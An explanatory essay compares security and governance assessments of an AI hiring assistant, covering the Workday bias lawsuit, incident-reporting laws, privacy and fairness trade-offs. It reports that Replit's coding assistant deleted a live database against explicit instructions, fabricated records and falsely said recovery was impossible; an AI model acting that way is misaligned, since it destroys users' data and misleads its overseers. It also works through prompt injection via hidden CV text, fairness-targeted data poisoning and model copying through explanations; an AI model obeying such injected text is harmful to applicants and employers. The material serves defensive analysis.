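The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let Mobley proceed on a theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. The order, issued on May 16, 2025, allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations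 at that stage, so the order is not a finding that the software discriminates.

In June 2026 the judge refused to remove the claims under California law from the case, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340. They point out that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race to the software. Karvonen and Marks's experiment makes this plausible for language models, though it did not test Workday's tools.

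On November 10 Workday opposed the larger classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

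That last comparison weakens the personal accounts but is little evidence of the software's overall effect. Employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or one for every 13, so rejection is the usual result with or without AI. Finding a disparity would require comparing how the software scored older and younger applicants for similar jobs. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. That missing data would also prevent anyone from calculating an impact ratio.

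The federal and state governments are moving in different directions on such claims. Pinto Brown PLLC's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcement based on disparate impact. That leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The judge in Mobley's case will hear both of Workday's disputes with the plaintiffs on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software disadvantaged older applicants.

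## How a security team and a governance team assess the same hiring system

Nobody in the Workday case alleges that anyone attacked the software. A security test could have found no fault with it, and the court would have learned nothing from the result about Derek Mobley's complaint. Conversely, an employer could make the mistake of publishing a good impact ratio for an assistant that any applicant can manipulate.

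Suppose a company asks both teams to assess the hiring assistant before recruiters start using it. The table shows what each team typically looks for, although some companies divide the work differently.

| Point of comparison | Security team | Governance team |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an adversary? | Yes, one who chooses the input and learns from failure | Usually not, because ordinary applicants, managers and data can produce the harm |
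| Which case matters? | The worst one an attacker can bring about | The typical result for each group of applicants |
| Whose loss counts? | Mainly the company's, and that of people whose data it holds | Mainly the applicants' |
| What counts as evidence? | A working attack, attack success rates, logs | Selection and error rates, documents, records of who decided what |
| How often do they check? | Continuously, with new tests after each change | At intervals, often yearly, and after major changes |
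| What is a remedy? | Block the attacker's route, undo the damage, restrict the assistant | Change the model or the criteria, reconsider rejected applicants, or stop using the assistant |
| Who must hear about a failure? | Managers, the supplier and sometimes a regulator, within hours or days | Applicants and auditors, usually with no fixed deadline |

### An attack that works once in 200 attempts

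Suppose hidden text in a CV wins an undeserved interview once in every 200 attempts. An audit that uses only honest CVs can't reveal this weakness. An audit of real applications would do little better. If 1% of 10,000 CVs contained an injection, as in hireEZ's records, there would be 100 attempts and a 61% chance that none succeeded. Even one success would hardly affect the results. If the assistant selected 1,500 of 5,000 applicants from one group and 1,350 of 5,000 from another, one extra selection in the second group would raise the impact ratio from 0.900 to 0.901.

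An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). One applicant could make that many attempts by sending the same CV to 100 employers that use the assistant. The 39% is only a rough guide because those attempts would not be fully independent, since the same text might fail everywhere for the same reason.

Suppose nobody attacks the assistant, but it selects 30% of one group and 27% of another, as in the example above. The security team might commission a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The testers could submit 1,000 hostile CVs and accurately report that the assistant resisted every attack, but the second group would still get three fewer interviews per 100 applicants than the first.

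Although one working PDF can prove that the assistant is open to attack, a single rejection almost never proves that it treats a group unfairly, so the governance team can find that disadvantage only by counting many ordinary decisions. Chance alone would produce a gap of three percentage points or more nearly 30% of the time with 500 applicants in each group, but only about once in 1,000 times with 5,000 in each group.

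### Losses, records and repairs

Both teams can overlook the person most directly harmed by a successful injection. Suppose the company interviews ten people, and hidden text in a CV moves an applicant from 40th place to third. The person who would have come tenth loses an interview. The security team may record that the ranking lost its integrity, and the governance team may see no change in any group's selection rate. Someone has to remove the doctored CV and rank the others again to identify that person.

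The teams also need different records. David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early. These logs may show how the assistant produced a score but not the applicant's sex, age or ethnicity. The governance team needs those details, along with the final decisions and, ideally, evidence of how well the people hired later did their jobs.

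A yearly check would be useless against something like the LiteLLM malware, which was available for about two and a half hours. But the governance team can't check for bias as often as security monitoring checks for attacks, because an employer with 500 applicants a year in each group would have only about 40 a month, and a monthly impact ratio would mostly reflect chance. The law doesn't always require security tests more often than fairness tests. New York City requires a bias audit every year, while EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, a summary of the European Union's rules for banks, insurers and similar firms, gives once every three years as the minimum frequency for penetration tests based on the threats a firm faces.

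A security repair is usually urgent. The team deletes the hostile document, replaces any stolen passwords and removes a permission the assistant did not need. If the governance problem is a faulty update that has lowered one group's scores for six months, correcting the model helps only future applicants. The company also has to decide whether to reopen old applications, even though it has already filled some of the jobs.

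### Testing a system under pressure

McNamara works for US Army Cyber Command as a threat hunter. Threat hunters search an organisation's systems for attackers that its automatic defences have missed. He argues that governance frameworks mostly cover whether an AI system behaves as intended under expected conditions, while threat hunters ask how it behaves under attack or when conditions deteriorate.

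He assumes that somebody will eventually probe or misuse any system exposed to users, outside data or a network. His example is a hospital that introduces an AI tool to help with triage or clinical notes. A governance committee would consider privacy notices, the supplier and the rules on human oversight. Threat hunters would ask whether an attacker could slowly make the tool's output worse, what records would show it, and what happens when busy staff come to depend on the tool. Because real conditions seldom match those in the policy documents, he wants security staff to help choose, plan and monitor AI systems rather than be called in after something goes wrong.

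A pressure test of the hiring assistant might combine hidden text with a realistic workload. A recruiter who normally reviews 40 CVs a week might have to review 900 after a popular advertisement. The assistant could behave the same way in both weeks, but the recruiter would have far less time to notice a strange score.

McNamara's description is a little unfair to governance teams. An assistant trained to imitate managers who preferred men may work as its developer intended, and a good governance team would object to that intention. His argument also rests mainly on professional experience, and he does not compare companies that involved security staff early with companies that did not.

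He is also wrong that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework names prompt injection; only the 2024 companion document does. NIST published the framework in January 2023, a month before Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". A company that has worked through only the framework could therefore miss the attack.

An obvious objection to McNamara's argument is that the same major governance frameworks already include security. NIST lists it among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. A governance team that followed these texts closely would have to ask about hostile CVs. But a framework can call for an assessment of attacks without teaching anyone how to test for them. An employment lawyer can mark security as covered after reading a supplier's assurance, while a penetration tester would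 ask to test the system with a PDF. McNamara's criticism describes how companies do the work much better than it describes what the frameworks contain.

### How much a recruiter's review protects

McNamara doubts that having a person "in the loop" achieves much if that person lacks the time or information to disagree with the system. He has seen care teams accept an AI recommendation so readily that it became the decision. He also cites a 2024 survey in which security centres ignored 62% of their alerts and analysts became 40% less accurate after long shifts. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, provides more direct evidence, because reading alerts is rather different from reading CVs.

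*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how a computer aid affected people's performance in a simulated flight task. Some participants had an aid that was very reliable but occasionally failed to alert them to an event. They responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, while participants without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

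Professional training reduces the effect but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

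In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it up to about 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and had less at stake than an employer would.

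In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied 181 professional recruiters. Those who believed their AI system was high-quality put in less effort and judged CVs less accurately than those who had been told theirs was weaker. Recruiters may therefore give an assistant with an excellent record the least scrutiny on the rare CV that fools it.

But people don't always defer to machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it predicted better than they did. A recruiter might ignore good advice after one absurd score. The evidence supports McNamara's claim that a reviewer's presence doesn't guarantee oversight, but the protection a reviewer provides varies with the person, the task and the person's experience of the system.

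Even with a fairly good reviewer, a determined attacker has a reasonable chance of success. If recruiters caught half of the injections that fooled the assistant, the success rate would fall from one in 200 attempts to one in 400. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker would still have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. Recruiters who accepted nearly every score would also pass on most of the assistant's bias.

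The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval requests can create an "illusion of oversight" when users approve them without proper review. An employer can check for this by giving recruiters a few test CVs with deliberately wrong scores, during both quiet and busy weeks, and counting how many scores they correct. Some of the wrong scores should come from hidden text and others from a simulated bias against one group, because recruiters may be better at noticing one than the other.

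### Replit and the argument for merging teams

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, goes further than McNamara. Its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* is a guide to autonomous systems for developers, security staff and managers. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report*, OWASP argues that companies can no longer treat safety and security as separate disciplines once a system can act on its own and use tools. Safety here concerns harm that a system causes without an attacker, and security concerns harm that an attacker causes through it. If an agent has more access than it needs, both mistakes and attacks can cause harm through that excess access.

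Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a failure that involved no attacker. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding assistant. The assistant deleted a live production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

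That repair would also help against an attacker. A prompt injection could have led the assistant to issue the same deletion command, but the command would have failed if the assistant had no access to the live database. A team that investigated only attacks might have closed the Replit case after learning there was no intruder. The Frontier Model Forum's description of agent security includes accidental harm from an agent's actions.

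The hiring assistant could fail in the same way. A recruiter might ask it to tidy up duplicate applications, and it might delete 400 genuine ones. The company would need the same backups and limits on deletion whether the cause was a misunderstanding or hidden text in a CV. It would also need someone to investigate before the cause was known.

OWASP's argument works less well for fairness. Limiting an agent's permissions can stop it from deleting records, but the company has given the hiring assistant permission to score CVs. If the assistant systematically gives lower scores to people with career breaks, it does so using access it is supposed to have. Fixing this takes statistics, employment law and a judgement about what the job requires, which a review of permissions does not provide.

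A merged team could also neglect slow problems. A leak of applicants' records needs an immediate response, while a gap of three percentage points may take months to measure. A manager with one budget for both would probably put the leak first each time. Governance staff also need enough independence to report that the assistant should not be used at all, which may be difficult if they work for the person who approved it.

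A company can get much of the benefit by having the teams share alerts and investigations while each keeps its own tests and its own route to senior management. If graduates of one college suddenly start getting higher scores, the cause could be an instruction saved in the assistant's memory, poisoned training data or a legitimate update that learned from a few good hires. McNamara expects the first sign of many attacks to be a subtle change like this. A security team that finds no intruder should pass the case to the governance team rather than close it, and the governance team should ask about tampering before it retrains the model.

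### Which incidents the employer must report

Help Net Security lists incident-reporting deadlines from four laws as evidence that regulators now set these deadlines in hours. They range from four hours under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) to 15 days under California's SB 53. Most employers would not have to meet any of the four. The list omits the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the law most likely to apply to a hiring assistant in Europe.

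| Law | Who must report | First deadline | Could it apply to this employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Yes, if it recruits in the EU |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | Only in a sector such as health, energy or food production |
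| DORA | Financial firms | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it | Only if it is a bank, insurer or other financial firm |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Not as a user of someone else's model |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier AI models | 72 hours, once the law takes effect | Not as a user of someone else's model |

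The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. These are nearly the same properties that the security team protects. The employer must report only significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. Giving one applicant an undeserved interview would be unlikely to qualify. For a significant incident, the employer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

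NIS2 covers cloud providers and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, so the assistant's supplier may have to report an incident even if the employer doesn't have to. Any organisation can also voluntarily report incidents, as well as near misses, where an attack could have caused harm but didn't.

Banks and other financial firms generally report under DORA instead. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), the four-hour deadline starts when the firm classifies the incident as major, not when it first notices a problem. The firm would normally have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. If it classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision.

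Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday an employer in the EU discovers that hidden text in a CV has made the assistant email 300 applicants' records to a stranger. Under the GDPR, the employer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell its data protection authority. It must also tell the applicants without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk. A hospital covered by NIS2 must also send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday if the incident is significant. A bank that classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m. on Monday must report it under DORA by 7 p.m. that day. The GDPR deadline would also apply if the assistant had sent the records by mistake, because the law covers accidental disclosure.

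The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches may change. CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus* says the European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notification only of breaches that pose a high risk to people. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that two EU data protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026. The Commission also wants a single European portal for reporting incidents under several laws. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed in October 2026 to seek a separate portal in each country instead. The 72-hour limit remains for now, as negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

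The American laws in the table, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, instead concern frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, and the risk of disasters such as mass deaths. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to tell the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It does not regulate companies that merely deploy AI as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. An American employer that leaked CVs would need to look at state data-breach laws, which exist in all 50 states.

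If the governance team found an impact ratio of 0.67 on the same Monday, that alone would not trigger a deadline under any of the five laws, because nobody has disclosed or tampered with data and the assistant is working normally. The EU AI Act comes closer to covering such a case. Its Article 73 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. Unlawful discrimination could qualify. But the duty does not cover hiring systems until December 2027, when their high-risk classification takes effect, and a low ratio alone would not prove a breach.

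### Who is responsible for AI risk

Surveys suggest that companies often divide responsibility for AI among several people. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), which surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024, 28% of respondents at organisations using AI said the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said the board did. On average, respondents named two leaders as jointly responsible. Sharing responsibility can bring in both security and governance expertise, but each leader may assume that the other has tested the hiring assistant.

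In the *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2024) from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), 69% of the chief privacy officers surveyed had taken on responsibility for AI governance, and 37% for cybersecurity compliance. Many people in charge of AI governance therefore probably have no formal responsibility for security. The survey is less informative about companies without a chief privacy officer, which may have nobody in charge of either. McNamara cites the IAPP's 2025 report as finding that separate approaches to AI governance, cybersecurity and privacy are increasingly inadequate. The IAPP trains and certifies people in this field, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

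Dividing the work well helps only with systems the company knows about. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a public chatbot and asks for the best five is using a hiring system that neither team has assessed. Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI, or AI tools that staff use without approval. The figure appears to come from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which covers only organisations that have had a breach, so it may not represent companies in general.

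## Where security and governance measures help or hinder each other

### Controls that serve both teams

An employer that discovers recruiters pasting CVs into a public chatbot needs an inventory of its AI systems, listing the data each one handles, its supplier and the person responsible for it. The security team can use the inventory to decide what to test, and the governance team to decide which systems need a bias audit or a notice to applicants. The employer has to update the inventory whenever a system changes. Osborne Clarke warns that adding an agent to an existing product can require a company to review the data, recipients, retention periods and security measures again, even if staff see the agent as a minor improvement.

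Least access means giving a system only the data and tools its task requires, which limits both theft by attackers and misuse by staff. The similar principle of data minimisation in European privacy law limits an organisation to the personal data its purpose requires. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has also borrowed a rule from security. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* describes its "rule of 2", which, like Meta's Agents Rule of Two, calls for extra safeguards when an agent combines untrusted input, sensitive information and automatic actions. Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* reports that the AEPD also recommends separate compartments and retention periods for an agent's memory. These measures protect applicants' privacy and would also reduce how long a poisoned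 note stays in memory.

Least access is a strong protection against theft because ordinary software can enforce it whatever an attacker writes. It does little to make scores fairer, and it can hinder an auditor, who needs to see decisions about every applicant to check for bias. The company therefore has to set separate access limits for each role.

Records of where training data came from also help both the security team and the governance team. If a supplier turns out to have been compromised, the security team can find and remove the examples it provided. If the records show that 4,000 of 5,000 CVs came from one engineering office, the governance team has a likely explanation for skewed scores. The teams need different details, though, since a file's hash doesn't show which applicants are missing from the file.

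### Poisoning that makes a model unfair

An attacker can also poison training data to make a model discriminate. Solans, Biggio and Castillo demonstrated this in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) with planted examples that widened the gap between a model's results for different groups. The attack worked even when they designed the examples using a substitute for the target model. Someone who supplied a hiring assistant's training data could use this method against applicants from one group. The resulting rejections would be both a security problem, because the data was tampered with, and a governance problem, because the model was discriminating.

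Some methods of making a model fairer can make data poisoning easier. Chang and colleagues found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) that poisoning reduced accuracy more in models trained to equalise error rates than in models without that constraint. Suppose a company trains on 9,500 CVs from group A and 500 from group B, and an attacker adds 50 false ones to group B. The false CVs make up 0.5% of the total, but they carry about 4.5% of the weight if the training method weights the two groups equally.

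Cleaning the data can also harm a small group, because a filter that removes unusual examples may remove that group's data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which filters disproportionately removed African American Language from pretraining data. That finding concerns data cleaning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about defences against poisoning. A company can check its own filter by counting how many examples it removes from each group.

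Both poisoning studies were laboratory experiments on models much simpler than modern language models. They show that such attacks are possible, but not how often anyone attempts them.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Developers use differential privacy to limit what a trained model reveals about any one person, but it can make the model less accurate for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. The model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. The model trained with it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

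The loss comes from the way developers usually achieve the guarantee. Each training example produces a gradient, a set of changes to the weights that would help the model predict that example better. Gradients tend to be longer for examples the model handles badly. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1, and then adds random noise. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits, so a limit of 1 removes far more of the gradient for the 8s. A batch of 256 examples also contained only two or three 8s, so the noise could easily obscure their effect on the weights. With shortening but no noise, the model still recognised 93% of the 8s, so most of the damage came from combining the two.

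Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar disparities for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Later studies confirmed the effect but found that it varies. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy on two population datasets. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), a study of image generators, also found substantial variation among demographic groups.

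One proposed remedy was to choose training settings specifically for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tabular and image data. It found that the approach could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the disparity between groups. Trying out settings also leaks some private information. The paper further found that a disparity on one measure of performance did not imply a disparity on another. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) reports that limiting gradients in a smoother, adaptive way reduced the gaps between groups while keeping the formal privacy guarantee.

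The definition of differential privacy explains only part of the problem. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely, while ten records together can make it up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. The definition therefore stops a model from learning much from one or two people, but it leaves far more room to learn from a group of 500. For a group of that size, the training method probably causes more of the loss than the guarantee does.

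An employer that uses privacy-preserving training on CVs should compare each group's false-negative rate with the same group's rate under a model trained without it. The employer should also check how well each group is protected, since *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) found that groups contributing more to training faced higher risks of leakage.

### What explanations give away

Explanations help applicants challenge decisions and help auditors find mistakes, but they can also reveal whose records were in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri et al., 2019) shows this in a study of numerical explanations, including some that measure how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the output. Models tend to be more certain about records they trained on, so small changes to those records affect the output less and the numbers in the explanation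 vary less. Unusually low variation therefore suggests that a record was in the training data.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. Some attacks use counterfactuals, which tell someone what would have changed the decision, such as two more years of experience. On one credit dataset, such an attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. If half the people on the attacker's list had been in the training data, about 84% of its flags would be correct, but if only 1% had been, about 5% would be. In several other tests, the attack did little better than guessing.

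Explanations can also help someone copy a model. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a copy of a digit classifier needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the queries returned gradients, and 1,000 when they returned only labels. An applicant with a good copy of a scoring model could test CVs in private until one scored well. Other researchers have reconstructed a person's input data from a stolen explanation, so a recruiter who forwards a detailed explanation may be disclosing parts of the CV.

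Developers can reduce the leakage without giving up explanations. The defences in *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced it by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Most of this research concerns numerical explanations of image or tabular models. But an employer can give the explanation required by Article 86 of the EU AI Act in plain language, which contains much less information than a list of gradients, although applicants can still learn something from it about how to write a CV that scores well.

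### Logs that hold too much

Security staff want complete logs because they can't predict which event an attacker will cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. For the hiring assistant, that would mean copying every CV into the log, perhaps alongside the assistant's guess that a career break was due to illness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log itself becomes a valuable target.

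The law also requires organisations to keep records and to limit them. *Right to History* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and that the logs must be kept for at least six months. But European privacy law requires organisations to minimise personal data and often to erase it on request. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* explains that requests for access or erasure can cover an agent's logs, and that excessive logging can become intrusive monitoring.

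Replacing names with codes gives personal data only limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from coded data. CVs are especially hard to anonymise because a list of employers and dates can identify someone without a name.

Security teams prefer logs that nobody can alter, because attackers may try to erase their traces. But such logs make it difficult to honour a request to erase personal data. One solution is to encrypt the personal details and destroy the key when they must be erased. The log still shows that an event took place and that nobody has changed the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that software often calculates individual keys from a master key, in which case deleting only the individual key achieves nothing, because it can be calculated again. The paper leaves open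 whether destroying the right key would satisfy privacy law.

Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data by default, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. That reduces the risk of a leak at the supplier, but the customer may hold the only evidence of an attack. A short retention period can also result in lost evidence. A malicious email can sit in a mailbox for months before the assistant retrieves it, as EchoLeak showed, and by then the company may have deleted the record of its arrival.

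A company can keep tool calls, timestamps and file hashes for longer than the text of CVs, and require a second person's approval to read the text. This reduces what a thief could take, but investigators may later need something the company has deleted. The Frontier Model Forum still lists how to monitor agents without compromising privacy as an open research question.

### Bias audits and sensitive data

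A governance team that collects data on applicants' ethnicity or disability for a bias audit creates a file that could seriously harm the applicants if stolen. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) call detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data for this purpose but requires up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.

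Before the regulation passed, the EU's two data protection bodies asked legislators to allow such use only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reports. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, says the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. These legal and political judgements don't establish how often audit data leaks.

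The safeguards can also obstruct the audit. Under Article 4a, other parties may not access the sensitive data, which on a strict reading would exclude an independent auditor. The auditor could instead send the calculation to the employer and receive only the totals. The employer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it may have to ask applicants for it again before the next audit.

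Even totals can reveal individual results. If an audit reports that the assistant selected none of the three applicants in a group, anyone who knows one of them learns that this person wasn't selected. Adding a little random noise to the totals can prevent this, but it makes figures for small groups unreliable. If the assistant selected 40 of 200 people, an error of two changes the selection rate from 20% to 19% or 21%. If it selected 2 of 10, the same error could change the rate to 0% or 40%.

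The assistant itself never needs this data. If the company keeps it in a system the assistant cannot access, a prompt injection cannot expose it.

### Detectors that flag some people more often

A detector that screens CVs for hidden instructions protects the company, but its false alarms harm honest applicants. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on web pages with and without injections. The general-purpose model with the best overall score, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A much smaller detector that the researchers trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the format.

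Their data also suggests how a detector could become unfair to some applicants. In 24.4% of the attacks, the injected text was in a different language from the page, most often English on a page in another language. A detector trained on such examples might learn to treat a change of language as suspicious and flag a Spanish CV with English job titles.

Most evidence of uneven treatment comes from related systems. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models refused harmless requests more often in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons. But *TukaBench* (2026) found no clear difference in refusals between English and African languages. Safeguards can also block too little. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across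 Global Languages* (2026) found that protection against jailbreaks was generally weaker outside English. These studies give an employer good reason to test its own detector, but they do not show which applicants it will flag.

A standard bias audit could easily miss a detector that wrongly flags honest CVs from one group more often than another. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of honest CVs from the first group and 6% from the second, and the company rejects every flagged CV. If the assistant would otherwise select 30% of each group, the selection rates fall to 29.4% and 28.2%. The impact ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is still 0.96, even though the company has wrongly flagged 60 of every 1,000 honest applicants in the second group, compared with 20 in the first.

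Software can find hidden text by comparing the text stored in a PDF with the text visible on the page, which is better than having someone read every flagged CV. This check does not depend on the applicant's dialect. It misses instructions written in plain view, but a recruiter can see those.

### What openness gives defenders and attackers

A developer can publish a model's weights, its training data, its pipeline (the code and records of how it was built), or any combination. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how publishing each one affects security. The table adapts its main points.

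| What the developer publishes | How it can help defenders | How it can help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders can search for personal details, or for test questions that would inflate the model's results | It shows which languages have little safety training, where jailbreaks are more likely to work |
| Weights | Researchers can study and scan the model, and users know which version they are running | Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards, and attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others |
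| Training code | Reviewers can find malicious code or manipulation in the choice of training data | It can reveal details that make an attack more effective |
| Guardrails | Auditors can check whether they follow good practice | Some evidence suggests that attacks succeed more often when the attacker can examine them |
| Data filters | Regulators can check how the developer removes dangerous or personal material | An attacker can design poisoned data to pass them |

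Zingg and colleagues argue that faults are harder to fix in open models than in open-source software, although people often compare the two. Anyone can look for faults in open-source software, and a programmer can usually repair them by changing a few lines and sending users an update. Fine-tuning or unlearning may only hide a fault in a model, and retraining is expensive. The developer also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an attacker can keep using the faulty version. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours the attacker in jailbreaks and prompt injection.

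Even when a developer publishes a model's weights and training data, nobody can easily confirm that the weights came from that data, because training is expensive and a second run would almost certainly produce different weights. One possible solution is attested training, in which secure hardware signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. Researchers have so far demonstrated it only for small models and fine-tuning, and users would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer.

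Zingg and colleagues find that publishing data and weights does little to expose a poisoned model, because the data is too vast to inspect and scanners are unreliable. But publishing weights makes membership inference only slightly easier, so withholding them does little to protect training data from that attack.

Their conclusion about attackers depends on how hard models are to repair today. It comes from reviewing other people's experiments rather than counting attacks on open and closed models in use. They acknowledge that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models came from studying open ones. They recommend no single level of openness and advise users to consider each component separately.

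An employer can run an open model on its own computers, so CVs need not go to an outside provider. The employer also controls when the model changes. A provider can replace a hosted model without the customer noticing, and last year's bias audit would then describe a different system.

Job applicants gain little from having a hiring model's weights. They need to know that the employer uses AI, what criteria it applies and how to challenge a result. Regulators and auditors can examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement, which reveals much less to attackers than publication would.

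### Published and secret system prompts

Some developers publish their system prompts so people can see the instructions a model receives. Anthropic published a prompt of 31,881 characters on the day it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), describes a reported leak of 953,659 characters, about 30 times as long.

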